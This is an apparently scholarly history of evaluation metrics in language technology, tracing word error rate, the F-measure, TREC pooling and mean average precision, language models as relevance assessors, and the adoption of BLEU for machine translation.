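| A missing THE | An error, though sites could also report how many errors were of this kind |
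| ISN'T recognised as IS NOT | Two errors |

A grammar here is a set of restrictions on which words can follow which. BBN's standard grammar left a system with the equivalent of about 60 choices for each next word, compared with about 1,000 without it. The rule on sound-alikes was new in June 1988. Earlier tests had always counted confusing them as an error, but a consensus had grown that this was unfair to a system that had only the sound to tell them apart. Pallett expected the change to improve the no-grammar scores slightly. So the participants could revise a rule within a year when they agreed it was wrong.

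The argument for ignoring a missing THE was that the omission usually left the meaning intact and accounted for a large proportion of the errors in good systems. DARPA's evaluators kept the strict count, which treated the omission as an error, and allowed the lenient count only as a supplement. A rule that requires no judgement about meaning has some advantage when people may distrust the score, but Pallett does not give that as the reason.

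Melvyn Hunt, of Canada's National Research Council, raised a more basic objection. An alignment program looks for the cheapest match, so it pairs up words that agree only by coincidence and misclassifies errors when output is poor. Hunt simulated this for eight-word sentences and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. For a good recogniser the effect was tiny, with an estimated insertion rate of 2.46 percent against a true 2.54. For a very bad one it was large:

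| | True rate | Rate from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 19.0% | 19.4% |
| Deletions | 26.9% | 0.16% |
| Insertions | 100% | 73.2% |

The remaining reference words count as substitutions, so the word error rate is about 154 percent when it should be 181. The share of correct words hardly changes, and Hunt suggested that it was the more reliable measure.

Hunt also had a procedure that used the start and end times of words, so that a word would count only if the system recognized it in the right place. According to Pallett, the evaluators judged that the added precision was not worth the cost of marking those times by hand, particularly for good systems. This looks sensible given Hunt's own figures. Word error rate was therefore not locked in at this stage, since its users knew of an alternative and considered it worse value for money.

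By June 1988 the instructions required sites to use the bureau's software and reference spellings, report all three kinds of error, and give a total that included them. Sites also had to hand over their output for further analysis, which would have made it possible to rescore it under another rule.

The evaluations were meant to protect DARPA from flattering demonstrations, but by October 1987 they were already under some pressure to show progress. For that month's evaluation, Pallett's team reused ten sentences from each of BBN's four earlier speakers, choosing ones on which BBN's system had made at least one error. The aim was "to facilitate demonstrations of incremental progress", though nobody completed the analysis.

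### From NIST's software to current speech benchmarks

NIST kept working on the alignment. In *Better Alignment Procedures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, Fisher and Fiscus proposed ways to align words by how similar they sound and to identify cases where one word is split in two or two are merged. These changes improved the program but kept the comparison of word strings. A decade after the first tests, Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues still reported word error rates in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*, now for radio and television news in English and other languages.

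The shared data was at least as important as the software and harder to distribute. *Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST* recounts that the institute first used magnetic tapes, which were often unreadable, then video cassettes and digital audio tape, before it settled on CD-ROMs. A laboratory that wanted to take part could eventually obtain recordings, reference transcripts and a scoring method that worked together. This resembles the interlocking parts in David's account of the typewriter, although none of these documents shows that a laboratory kept the metric because it fit with the other parts.

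Speech benchmarks now face the normalisation problem again because modern systems produce ordinary written text. Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2022) observe in *ESB* that datasets differ in punctuation and capitals, and that many recognisers need separate adjustments for each dataset. A developer who knows in advance that a test ignores capitals can remove them from the output before scoring. ESB therefore requires a system to use the same processing on every dataset. This difficulty couldn't arise in 1987, when a single corpus had a single standard spelling.

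Systems can also learn patterns specific to a fixed, open benchmark and so improve their scores without getting better at recognising speech, as Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird warn in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*. The organisers of the 1987 tests had the same worry on a much smaller scale. Pallett forbade tuning on the test sentences but let sites reuse them to compare algorithms and grammars, and conceded that extensive reuse amounted to training on the test. Some of the grammars already fitted the full set of sentences, including the test material. Later researchers tested the separate question of whether a lower word error rate makes a recogniser more useful.

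### Copying the method to language understanding

DARPA next wanted to score systems that answer questions. Bates, Boisen and Makhoul explain in *Developing an Evaluation Methodology for Spoken Language Systems* that speech recognition had been easier to score because its output is a string of words, and people can readily agree on the right one. For a question about flights, evaluators have to agree on the form of an answer, which answer is right, and how to compare the system's answer with the right one.

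A committee under Pallett spent much of its effort agreeing on definitions, such as what "mid-day" meant and whether a snack counted as a meal. It then wrote a minimal correct answer for each question, along with the database command that produced it. A system could include extra information without losing credit, so one that printed every detail of a flight could give the same reply to questions about its arrival time, destination and meal service and get full marks for each.

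The test also left out any question that this procedure couldn't score. The first round, in June 1990, used 90 questions, none of which depended on an earlier question or were too vague to have a single answer. This excluded "Which of those flights are non-stop?", although people often ask such questions. Bates and colleagues openly acknowledged that the scoring method had narrowed the task, and they hoped to add further classes of question later.

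The evaluation's organizers at first expected to report a single percentage correct. Once they saw that some systems left questions unanswered, they reported right, wrong and unanswered separately, but put off deciding how heavily to penalize a wrong answer.

### The Message Understanding Conferences and the F-measure

DARPA also funded the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), in which systems filled in forms with facts extracted from news reports and other messages. Each entry in a form, such as the place of an attack or the name of a victim, is a slot. The reference is a form that a person has filled in.

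The conferences borrowed precision and recall from text retrieval, counting slot entries where retrieval counts documents. Word error rate was a less obvious fit for this task because most of a message is irrelevant and a system must decide how much to extract. But precision and recall together don't always produce a ranking of systems, and Church and Hestness write that it is often convenient to reduce them to a single figure of merit.

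The organisers found theirs in C. J. van Rijsbergen's textbook *Information Retrieval* (1979). With P for precision and R for recall, van Rijsbergen defined a measure of error,

$$E = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha/P + (1-\alpha)/R}$$

where α between 0 and 1 sets the weight of precision. The MUC version turned this around so that higher is better, with F = 1 − E, and replaced α by 1/(β² + 1). Rearranging gives

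$$F = \frac{(\beta^2+1)PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

A larger β gives more weight to recall. With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and F is their harmonic mean. The name seems to be partly an accident. Van Rijsbergen briefly called the error function F before renaming it E, so the letter now stands for the opposite of what it did in his book.

The harmonic mean penalizes imbalance between precision and recall. Suppose one system has 80 percent precision and 20 percent recall, and another has 50 percent on both. Both have an ordinary average of 50, but with β = 1 the first scores 32 and the second 50. If a user who cares more about precision sets β to 0.5, both score exactly 50. The formula can fit different needs, much as the choice of p did in SimpleQA, but only if somebody chooses β with a use in mind. The F score alone doesn't show which system is more cautious.

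F also charges errors differently from word error rate. Let C be the number of correct entries, S the number of wrong ones, D the number missing and I the number of extra ones. Precision is then C/(C + S + I) and recall is C/(C + S + D), and with β = 1

$$1 - F = \frac{2S + D + I}{2C + 2S + D + I}$$

The F-measure counts a wrong entry as two errors, because it lowers both precision and recall, and a missing or extra entry as one. Word error rate counts each of these as one error. A system therefore scores better under F if it leaves a slot blank than if it fills it wrongly, whereas omitting a word and getting it wrong raise word error rate equally.

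The resulting incentive is unusual because the confidence a system needs before adding an entry depends on how good the system already is. F equals 2C, where C is the number of correct entries, divided by the number of entries the system makes plus the number in the reference. One more entry, with probability p of being right, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F when p is greater than F/2. A system with an F of 50 percent should therefore make any entry that it thinks has more than a 25 percent chance of being right. At an F of 90 percent, the threshold rises to 45 percent. It never exceeds 50 percent, even where users would want much more caution.

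The MUC organisers changed their scoring rules from one conference to the next, even though this made results harder to compare. Chinchor (1992), in *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics*, reports that scoring at the fourth conference, held in Virginia in June 1992, was stricter than at the third, so the systems had improved more than their scores suggested. Readers comparing the two sets of scores had to allow for the difference themselves.

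The organisers made a larger change a year later, at the fifth conference, one conference after the F-measure was introduced. Chinchor and Sundheim's paper on that conference describes new official metrics based on error rates, with precision and recall kept only as "unofficial" measures. The organisers had the authority to make this change for everyone who took part.

Researchers on a new task adopted the F-measure even after error rates had officially replaced its components, precision and recall. In 1998, DARPA's broadcast news evaluation included a test of finding names of people, places and organisations in speech. Slides from Mississippi State University on that evaluation suggest that word error rate might not be the best measure when the aim is to extract content, and define the F-measure as the alternative, using the same slots as the Message Understanding Conferences.

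This is closer to lock-in than the early history of word error rate, because the organisers had publicly preferred another rule. But the second condition concerns the metric's users, and the evaluators of 1998 may simply have found precision and recall easier to interpret. Organisers could change a rule for all participants at once, which looked like a remedy in theory, but evidently they could do so only at their own conference.

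## The documentary record: retrieval campaigns from Cranfield to TREC

The Message Understanding Conferences borrowed precision and recall from text retrieval, where researchers had shared test data since the 1960s. The retrieval researchers' testing method comes largely from Cyril Cleverdon, librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, and the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) still uses a version of it. NIST hosts both TREC and the speech evaluations, and both began with DARPA money, but TREC's participants have had much more say over the rules.

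### The Cranfield experiments

In the 1950s, librarians argued about how to index documents, mostly on philosophical grounds, according to *On the history of evaluation in IR* (Robertson, 2008). Cleverdon wanted an independent experiment instead. In the first Cranfield project, which reported in 1962, experts indexed 18,000 papers under four rival schemes, and searchers put 1,200 questions to the indexes. Each question came from one paper, and a search succeeded if it found that paper. The schemes scored about the same. The one that came last moved to first when the researchers changed the layout of its card index, so implementation details may have mattered more than the principles in dispute.

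Critics objected that searching for one known paper tests only recall, since a search can find it while also returning any number of irrelevant documents. For the second project, Cleverdon therefore took about 200 recent papers and asked each paper's author to write down the question behind the work and rate how relevant each reference was to it. Students then went through the whole collection and sent the authors any other documents that looked relevant. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) reports that the resulting test collection had 1,400 documents, 221 questions and a set of relevance judgements. Anyone who had all three could score a new search method without recruiting users.

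This design makes large simplifications. Slides from NIST by Ellen Voorhees, who later ran TREC, list its assumptions:

- A document is relevant if it is on the right topic.
- Its relevance doesn't depend on what the user has already read.
- All relevant documents are equally desirable.
- The user's need stays the same during the search.
- One set of judgements can stand for all users.
- The judges have found all the relevant documents.

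Under these rules, the tenth news report of a fire earns as much credit as the first. Researchers pointed out such problems early. William Goffman argued that a document may not be relevant if it repeats what the user has just read. In 1968 William Cooper complained that most measures did not account for how much material a user needs, and proposed measuring how far down a list the user must read to find it. Few people used Cooper's measure at the time, and Sanderson writes that researchers largely ignored these challenges for decades.

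Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton tested the assumption that a single set of relevance judgements is enough. They collected two sets for 48 queries, one from the people who wrote the queries and one from subject experts. The two groups often disagreed, but three versions of a search engine ranked in the same order under both sets of judgements. The disagreements were mostly about documents low in the rankings, which had little effect on the scores. Cleverdon got a similar result with the Cranfield data. Comparing three versions of one engine is a small test, but the results gave defenders of the method an answer to what Voorhees, in *The Evolution of Cranfield*, calls "fierce criticism from the start".

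### Pooling

The harder problem was the size of the collections. By the mid-1970s commercial services searched hundreds of thousands of documents, while researchers, who insisted on knowing every relevant document, commonly used collections of fewer than 12,000. TREC's 1999 collection had about 525,000 documents and 50 queries, which made about 26 million query-document pairs to judge. One person making two judgements a minute would need about a century of full-time work to judge them all.

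In 1975 Karen Spärck Jones and C. J. van Rijsbergen proposed a shortcut called pooling, in which assessors judge only the documents that at least one of several independent searches returns. Their plan for an "ideal" collection failed for lack of British funding. In 1990 DARPA paid NIST to build a large collection for its text research programme, TIPSTER, and NIST offered to share it with everyone. The first TREC took place in November 1992.

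TREC got its independent searches from research groups. Sanderson explains that Donna Harman, who led TREC, and her colleagues realised the groups would run the searches for free if they got the data in return. In TREC's main task, ad hoc retrieval, each group returned up to 1,000 ranked documents per query. NIST merged the top 100 from each selected submission, or run, into a pool. An assessor, usually the person who had written the query, then judged every document in the pool. Documents outside it counted as irrelevant.

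In 1999, 41 groups submitted 129 runs to TREC's ad hoc task, and NIST pooled 71 of them. Its assessors judged 86,830 query-document pairs, a third of one percent of those possible, and found 4,728 relevant. They counted a document as relevant if any piece of it was, however small. This rule suited the user TREC's designers had in mind, an information analyst who has to find everything on a subject. A researcher who later regraded the documents for 38 of the queries from the task's last two years found that about half of the relevant ones were only marginally relevant.

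### Average precision

Precision and recall treat search results as a set, but a modern search engine returns a ranked list. Average precision takes account of the order. At each rank that holds a relevant document, the scorer calculates the precision of the list down to that point, then adds up these values and divides by the number of relevant documents in the collection:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{N} P(k)\,\text{rel}(k)$$

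Here N is the length of the list, P(k) is the precision of the first k documents, rel(k) is 1 if document k is relevant and 0 otherwise, and R is the total number of relevant documents. Suppose a search returns five documents, and those at ranks 1, 3 and 5 are relevant:

| Rank | Relevant | Precision down to this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | no | |
| 3 | yes | 2/3 |
| 4 | no | |
| 5 | yes | 3/5 |

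If these are the only relevant documents in the collection, average precision is (1 + 0.667 + 0.6)/3 = 0.756. If the search missed two others, the sum stays the same but R is 5, so the score falls to 0.453.

Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of this figure over all queries, so each query has equal weight regardless of how many relevant documents it has. If a second query has three relevant documents and the system ranks them 6th, 9th and 10th, its average precision is 0.230 and the MAP for the two queries is 0.493.

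In its first year, TREC used an older version, which averaged smoothed precision values at eleven fixed levels of recall. It soon replaced this with the formula above, and the name "mean average precision" (MAP) came later. In 2008, The Noisy Channel's *thinking about ir evaluation* called average precision the primary measure in use and observed that most authors at SIGIR, a leading retrieval conference, justified their methods by showing a higher MAP.

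Average precision suits an analyst who wants every relevant document. A web user who looks at one page of results cares more about precision over the first ten or twenty documents, and the two measures can disagree. At the sixth TREC, seven groups searched both a 20-gigabyte collection and a 2-gigabyte subset of it. Precision over the first 20 documents was on average 39 percent higher on the large collection, because it held more relevant documents that could reach the top. When researchers studied this effect again with mean average precision (MAP), they saw no increase. A web user would have noticed the improvement, but a patent searcher who must find every relevant document might see none. Sanderson thinks precision at a cutoff is the better choice in most situations, but warns against assuming that either measure is always better.

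### The program trec_eval

NIST also gave away trec_eval, a program written by Chris Buckley that takes a run and a set of judgements and prints a long list of measures. NIST describes it as the TREC community's standard tool, and Sanderson reports that researchers generally treat it as the final authority on how to define many of the measures, although no paper seems to describe it.

This mattered for average precision because the formula Harman first published was wrong, and researchers who ran the program did not have to notice the error. The formula divided by the number of relevant documents retrieved instead of the number of relevant documents in the collection, and a journal version repeated the mistake. In the example, the misprinted formula gives 0.756 whether or not the search missed two relevant documents.

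The trec_eval program computed many measures at once, so groups that ran it could report a second measure with almost no extra work if the program included it. Newer measures often came as separate scripts with their own input formats, and researchers were slow to adopt them. This slow adoption is some evidence of lock-in, but it was partly due to the inconvenience of using a separate script, which each group would have faced even if every other group had switched.

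### What pooling does to a new kind of system

Pooling saves work by relying on the first participants' systems to find nearly every relevant document. A later system that works differently may find relevant documents they missed, but the scorer counts these as irrelevant because no assessor has judged them.

Suppose a new system ran the search in the example, and the document it ranked first was never in the pool. An old system returns the other two relevant documents at ranks 1 and 2 and misses the third.

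| | Average precision with complete judgements | Average precision with the pool's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| New system | 0.756 | 0.367 |
| Old system | 0.667 | 1.000 |

The new system is better but scores much worse. Its best result is officially not relevant, so it receives no credit and pushes the documents that do further down the list. The old system is not penalized for missing that document.

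TREC's organisers knew of this risk. Harman had assessors look at ranks 101 to 200 for some early runs, and they found 11 percent more relevant documents at the second TREC and 21 percent more at the third. Harman considered this acceptable. Missing documents matter most if they would have favoured a particular kind of system. In 1998 Justin Zobel, an outside researcher, devised a test for this. He removed the relevant documents that only one run had contributed, then rescored that run as if it had arrived too late for the pool. Scores fell by an average of 2.2 percent for the third TREC and 0.5 percent for the fifth. The organisers' stricter version, which removes everything that only one group found, lowered scores by 0.8 percent for the 1999 collection. Using a different assessor can change scores by as much, so the organisers judged these collections safe to reuse. Cross-language collections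 did worse, with drops of 6 to 8 percent.

A much larger effect appeared in 2005. In *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), three of them from NIST, investigated a run from Buckley's own company. The run built its searches from documents that assessors had judged relevant to the same query in an older collection, whereas most systems used the words in the query's title. It added 2,750 documents to the pool, including 405 relevant ones that no other run had contributed. Its MAP was 0.266, slightly above the median, but would have been 0.202 if it had not contributed to the pool.

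The explanation was the size of the collection. It held about a million news stories, twice as many documents as the older one, but NIST pooled only the top 55 documents from each run. Search engines tend to rank documents containing words from the query's title first, and a large collection has enough of those to fill the pool. The average title word appeared in 72 percent of the known relevant documents, compared with 59 percent in the older collection for the same 50 queries. In a collection of 25 million web pages, the figure was about 90 percent.

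In 2005, Zobel's test had shown only a slight problem with that web collection, with an average change of 3.9 percent. Almost all the participants had searched on title words and tended to miss the same documents, so removing one group's contribution changed little. Buckley and colleagues concluded that such collections are reliable for comparing systems that emphasise title words, but not for comparing others.

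A later test supported pooling. In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) tested the 1999 collection with three neural search systems and two conventional ones. They pooled the results with old runs that NIST had never pooled, and assessors judged 3,842 new documents, of which only 158 were relevant. Adding the new judgments hardly changed the MAP ranking of 134 runs. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, was 0.993, so only about one pair of runs in 300 changed order.

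However, the best neural system ranked only 51st or 52nd on this collection, and the researchers had not adapted any of the neural systems to it. A much better system might find more relevant documents that the pool had missed, though Voorhees and colleagues think this unlikely. They limit their claim to this collection and similarly built ones. Its pools were deep, and people had done some of the searching by hand. Those manual runs alone had contributed 1,131 of the relevant documents, of which the new pools would have recovered fewer than 100.

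Newer test collections are harder to build. *Too Many Relevants* (Voorhees, Craswell and Lin, 2022) reports that the TREC 2021 Deep Learning track failed to produce a reliable collection, because most queries had so many relevant documents that the judging budget ran out before assessors had found an adequate sample.

Treating unjudged documents as irrelevant does little harm when the pool is deep and varied for the size of the collection, but it can be quite unfair when the pool isn't. The most important cases may also go unrecorded. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) warns that researchers may drop a promising idea early because an old collection can't show that it works. Sanderson knew of only one run that a collection would have scored badly, the one from Buckley's company, but he added that few researchers check.

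Repairing the judgements also takes more work than changing a metric. A new formula is easy to apply to the nearly 500 runs TREC archived from its ad hoc years, but new judgements require human assessors. At two judgements a minute, the 2022 test took about 32 hours of assessors' time, and a full year's pool in the 1990s took about 75 working days.

### How TREC sets its rules

In DARPA's speech programme, a small group of contractors, NIST and a programme manager set the rules, and the scores helped to justify the budget. TREC has a programme committee, but research groups run most of its activities. Volunteers, many of them from universities, coordinate its seven tracks in 2026, each with its own task. In its call for 2027 tracks, TREC (2026) requires every existing track to reapply, and the committee will generally have to close one to add another. Participants pay their own expenses and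 can choose a track or leave.

TREC also restricts what participants can do with their scores. They must sign an agreement that forbids advertisements and national press releases based on the results, and allows comparisons with other named teams only when a statistical test supports them. Violators may lose the right to take part. The organisers want to keep commercial pressure out, and they tell newcomers in a guide that there is "no such thing as 'winning'". In a statement on advertising, they also note that a company may enter a research prototype instead of its product, or deliberately weaken one part of a system to study another.

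Participants still care how they rank. Robertson, whose team took part from the early years, writes that success brought "considerable kudos" and that the competitive side probably dominated for most people. Failure analysis declined as a result. A 1960s study of Medlars, a medical search service, had tried to trace every failed search to its causes, but such work became very unusual. The ban on advertising removed one reason to defend a flattering metric, but academic prestige remained another.

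Within a track, rules have been fairly easy to vary. The task of finding one known document used reciprocal rank, which gives 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. The question-answering track tried a confidence-weighted score, and the web track adopted graded relevance, which suits the discounted measures that many researchers later preferred to MAP. The coordinators of the interactive track went further and shifted the emphasis to controlled experiments within each group, because they had learned over three or four years that people search too differently for scores from different groups to be comparable.

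Outside the tracks, nobody had the authority to change the scoring rules. The ad hoc task ended in 1999, but its collections stayed in use. Of the 40 SIGIR 2004 papers Sanderson checked, 28 used TREC collections, and 17 of those used at least one from the ad hoc task. By then, users of the ad hoc collections had no annual meeting at which to agree on a new rule. Other campaigns also copied TREC's design, including one for Indian languages that began in 2008, and Sanderson warned that some organisers might be reproducing early TREC "too faithfully".

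TREC's larger effect came from giving away so much reusable material, along with a program that calculated the usual scores. Its governance probably wasn't what made outside change harder, since its organisers, like those of the Message Understanding Conferences, had no power over other people's papers. Whether mean average precision (MAP) was locked in is less clear. Some researchers preferred other measures, but there is little evidence that most authors who reported MAP shared that preference, or that they kept using MAP only because others did.

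### Language models as assessors

The current dispute at TREC is whether language models can replace human assessors. The main argument for using models is that they cost less. A model can also judge any document a new system returns, which would remove the problem of unjudged documents. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) cites evidence that models are often more consistent with themselves than people are.

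The results are fairly encouraging. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a study by Thomas and colleagues in which models labelled documents about as well as TREC's assessors and much better than crowd workers. Upadhyay and colleagues found that model and human judgements ranked systems in much the same order overall but agreed less on individual queries. On Portuguese collections, the agreement held for some measures but not for precision and recall over the first ten documents.

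*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) reports τ values of 0.8 and higher between rankings based on human and model judgements. At 0.8, the two rankings disagree on the order of one pair of systems in ten. That may be good enough to separate good systems from bad ones, but researchers usually want to know whether a new method is slightly better than the last.

Opponents argue that models can't make the fine distinctions between documents that people can. According to *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), some researchers hold that model judgements don't meet the requirements for a reliable collection and shouldn't fully replace human ones. Evaluation also risks becoming circular if a search engine ranks documents with the same model that judges them, since its score will tend to reflect the model's agreement with itself.

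*Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) notes that researchers have tested new systems on TREC's 2019 deep learning collection, probably hundreds of times. It suggests that repeated improvement on one fixed set of human judgements may fit systems to the opinions of the assessors who made them.

In its call for 2027, the programme committee classes automatic assessment as "research topics rather than accepted practice", but considers it necessary for tasks in which systems write answers. Tracks may use it if they explain how they will validate it, and agreement with past TREC rankings is not enough. TREC's *Call for Participation* describes a new track in 2026, AutoJudge, in which groups submit model judgements of other tracks' runs before the human judgements are ready. The coordinators then rank the models by how well they agree with people and analyse where they fail.

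Funding may settle the matter before the evidence does. NIST can't promise assessors for 2027 this far ahead, so TREC requires every proposal for that year to include a plan for judging relevance without NIST's resources.

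## The documentary record: machine translation and the adoption of BLEU

A TREC assessor judges a document once, and the judgement is reused for every search engine that returns it. In machine translation, each system writes new text, so somebody has to read each system's output. DARPA paid for this reading in a series of evaluations from 1992 to 1994. In 2001 IBM offered DARPA a formula, BLEU, that could score a new translation without anyone having to read it.

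### DARPA's human judges

DARPA's translation programme began in 1991 and funded three systems that were hard to compare. IBM's Candide used statistics to translate French. Pangloss, from a group of universities, used linguistic knowledge to translate Spanish. Dragon Systems' Lingstat helped a person translate Japanese.

For the first evaluation, in 1992, professionals translated Wall Street Journal articles into the three languages, and the systems translated them back into English. Twelve people then answered multiple-choice questions about these translations. Panels of three professional translators also graded the systems' output, and *Evaluation of Machine Translation* (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993) reports that this took them an average of 26 minutes per passage.

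Both tests had problems. As White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, explain, a poor result on the questions might be the fault of whoever had translated the article out of English. Translators with the right languages could rarely spare a week or more for a panel, and the panels found it hard to agree. The organisers therefore turned to people who needed to know only English, and measured three things:

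- Adequacy is how much of the information in a professional translation also appears in the system's output. Judges rated each fragment of a sentence from 1 to 5.
- Fluency is how far each sentence reads like good English, again from 1 to 5. Judges did not see the professional translation.
- Informativeness is the share of multiple-choice questions about an article that a reader of the output can answer.

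In a trial on the 1992 translations, rating adequacy took 11 minutes per passage and rating fluency took 4, and each measure separated the systems more clearly than the panels had. But people still disagreed a great deal, so the organisers collected more judgements. *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) reports that the 1993 round used eleven evaluators and produced over 12,500 ratings and answers. In January 1994, thirty people spent a day each on the task and produced 23,060. The next round collected five times as many per system and ran from August to November. Afterwards, White (1995) suggested in *Approaches to Black Box MT Evaluation* that 20 articles per language might have done as well as 100, and that adequacy and informativeness overlapped enough to drop one of them.

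The organisers also stopped testing translations that a person had helped to produce, although they expected almost every practical system to involve people. Those scores had depended too much on the person's skill and the design of the screen. The organisers narrowed the task to get a clean measurement, as had happened with DARPA's questions about flights.

In *A Task-Oriented Evaluation Metric for Machine Translation*, White and Taylor (1998) wrote that the cost of DARPA's method "is high", without giving a figure in dollars. They wanted a cheaper test that would also reflect what people do with translations. They planned to rank tasks by how bad a translation could be and still be usable for each, from discarding irrelevant documents up to publishing. They would then use a short file of test phrases, still scored by people, to predict which of these tasks a system was good enough for.

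### How BLEU works

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, did away with the readers altogether, except to write the reference translations. Their formula counts the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that the output shares with one or more references. For each n from 1 to 4,

$$p_n = \frac{\text{n-grams in the output that match a reference, after clipping}}{\text{all n-grams in the output}}$$

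Clipping limits the number of matches counted for an n-gram to the most times it occurs in any single reference. Without clipping, the output "the the the the" would have a one-word precision of 4/4 against any reference that contains "the". If the reference contains "the" twice, clipping reduces the precision to 2/4.

The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP):

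$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

Here c is the length of the output and r is the reference length closest to c. Without the brevity penalty, a system could score well by outputting only the few words most likely to be correct. Recall prevents this in the F-measure, but ordinary recall would be awkward with several references, because a good translation uses only one of the alternative wordings.

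Suppose the reference is "the minister did not sign the agreement on Monday". One system drops the word "not", and another writes "declined to" in place of "did not":

| | the minister did sign the agreement on Monday | the minister declined to sign the agreement on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 8/8 | 7/9 |
| Two-word runs | 6/7 | 5/8 |
| Three-word runs | 4/6 | 3/7 |
| Four-word runs | 2/5 | 2/6 |
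| Geometric mean | 0.691 | 0.513 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.882 | 1 |
| BLEU (out of 100) | 61.0 | 51.3 |

The sentence that says the opposite of the reference scores higher than the one that says almost the same. A third version, "the minister left the agreement unsigned on Monday", is also a good paraphrase, but it scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, and a geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero.

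In practice zeros are rare, because the scorer adds up the counts over a whole test set before it calculates the precisions. A second reference can also help. If it happened to contain "the minister declined to sign the agreement", the paraphrase in the table would score 100, but nobody can write down every good translation of a sentence.

### The original comparison with human judges

Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU would misjudge single sentences but expected the errors to average out over a test set. To check, they took translations of Chinese news from three commercial systems and two people. Twenty judges, none of them a professional translator, rated 250 of the translated sentences from 1 to 5. Ten were native English speakers who saw only the English, and the other ten were native Chinese speakers who could compare it with the original. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings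 was 0.99 for the first group and 0.96 for the second.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because each correlation comes from only five points and the two human translators scored far above the three machines. A rule that gave 1 to any person and 0 to any machine would have had a correlation of 0.95 with BLEU. A better test of BLEU would be whether it can rank machines against each other.

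Papineni and colleagues made a fairly modest claim for BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy". They offered it as a substitute for skilled judges when researchers need results quickly or often. They thought translation research had plenty of good ideas that nobody had yet evaluated.

### Why DARPA and NIST adopted it

DARPA had helped fund IBM's work, and the contractors in its new language programme, TIDES, heard about BLEU at a meeting in Philadelphia in July 2001. The best account of what happened next is *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2002), by George Doddington of NIST. Doddington called evaluation an "extremely helpful forcing function" in language research, but one that had done little for translation because human judgement was slow and expensive. He thought BLEU elegant, and considered its correlation with human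 judgement "far more important". As a result, DARPA commissioned NIST to build a scoring program from IBM's idea, and by 2002 this was the primary measure for translation research in TIDES.

Doddington also ran the better test. The human ratings from the expensive 1994 evaluations still existed, so he could use them to validate BLEU as a cheap replacement. Among machine systems, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 in every comparison except the fluency of translations from Japanese, where the systems were very close in quality. BLEU ranked professional translators above the machines but was much worse at ranking them against each other, perhaps because the differences between them were too subtle for n-grams to capture. This was not a problem in 2002, but it gave reason to expect that BLEU would rank machines poorly if they ever became nearly as good as people. The newest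 data, from 2001, were also incomplete, because judges had rated only the six commercial systems and none of the nine research systems.

NIST chose Doddington's modified version of IBM's formula for its own evaluations. This version, which became known as the NIST score, gives more weight to rare n-grams, replaces the geometric mean with an arithmetic one and penalizes small differences in length less. On all four data sets, it was more stable than BLEU and agreed better with human ratings of adequacy, but it agreed better with fluency ratings on only one.

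Yet NIST later switched to BLEU. Its scoring program offered BLEU as an option from April 2002 and printed both NIST and BLEU scores by default from November 2003 (NIST, 2007). In its plan for the 2005 evaluation, NIST promised to publish "official BLEU-4 scores" for each participant (NIST, 2005). In the 2006 evaluation, it also used three other automatic metrics and human judges, and noted that no single metric captured every aspect of performance, but it included only BLEU scores in the public results (NIST, 2006). BLEU was still the official metric in the results released in 2008 (NIST, 2008).

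NIST had its own formula and evidence that it was better, but gave it up for one that was becoming standard elsewhere. This looks like lock-in, but the plans and release notes don't include a reason for the change. NIST may have wanted its scores to be comparable with those in published papers. It may also have changed its mind about its own formula, since a score that rewards rare words heavily gives less credit for putting words in the right order.

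Later writers have sometimes simplified this history. In *What do the metrics mean?*, Downie and Moorkens (2026) credit the US Defense Department with the first automatic translation metrics and cite a 1994 paper by White and colleagues, but DARPA's measures at that time all relied on human readers. They also write that BLEU allowed several references only "in time", but IBM's original formula already had a rule for choosing among references, and Doddington used as many as eight.

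Their more important claim is that such metrics were meant only to help developers improve their systems. That is close to what Papineni and colleagues wrote, but within a year DARPA had made BLEU's descendant its primary measure. NIST (2002) also noted in the plan for its first open evaluation that later rounds might use only automatic scoring "if that proves adequate".

The early papers are good evidence that speed, cost and correlation with human judgments mattered to the people who chose BLEU. They are weaker evidence that BLEU was the best automatic metric available, because Doddington compared it only with variants of itself.

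### How BLEU spread

NIST's open evaluations gave researchers several reasons to use an n-gram score. Entry was free, and anyone could download the scoring program and run it on their own data. A group that emailed its translations to NIST usually received its automatic scores within minutes, while human ratings came only at the workshop. By 2005 the ratings came after the workshop, and NIST's schedule listed no date for them.

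The scores also became more public. In 2002 NIST released results only to the participants and their government sponsors, but from 2005 it posted each participant's BLEU score on its website. In *The machines do the translating*, a post on Google's blog announcing the company's entry, Och (2005) wrote that universities, government laboratories and companies from all over the world took part that year.

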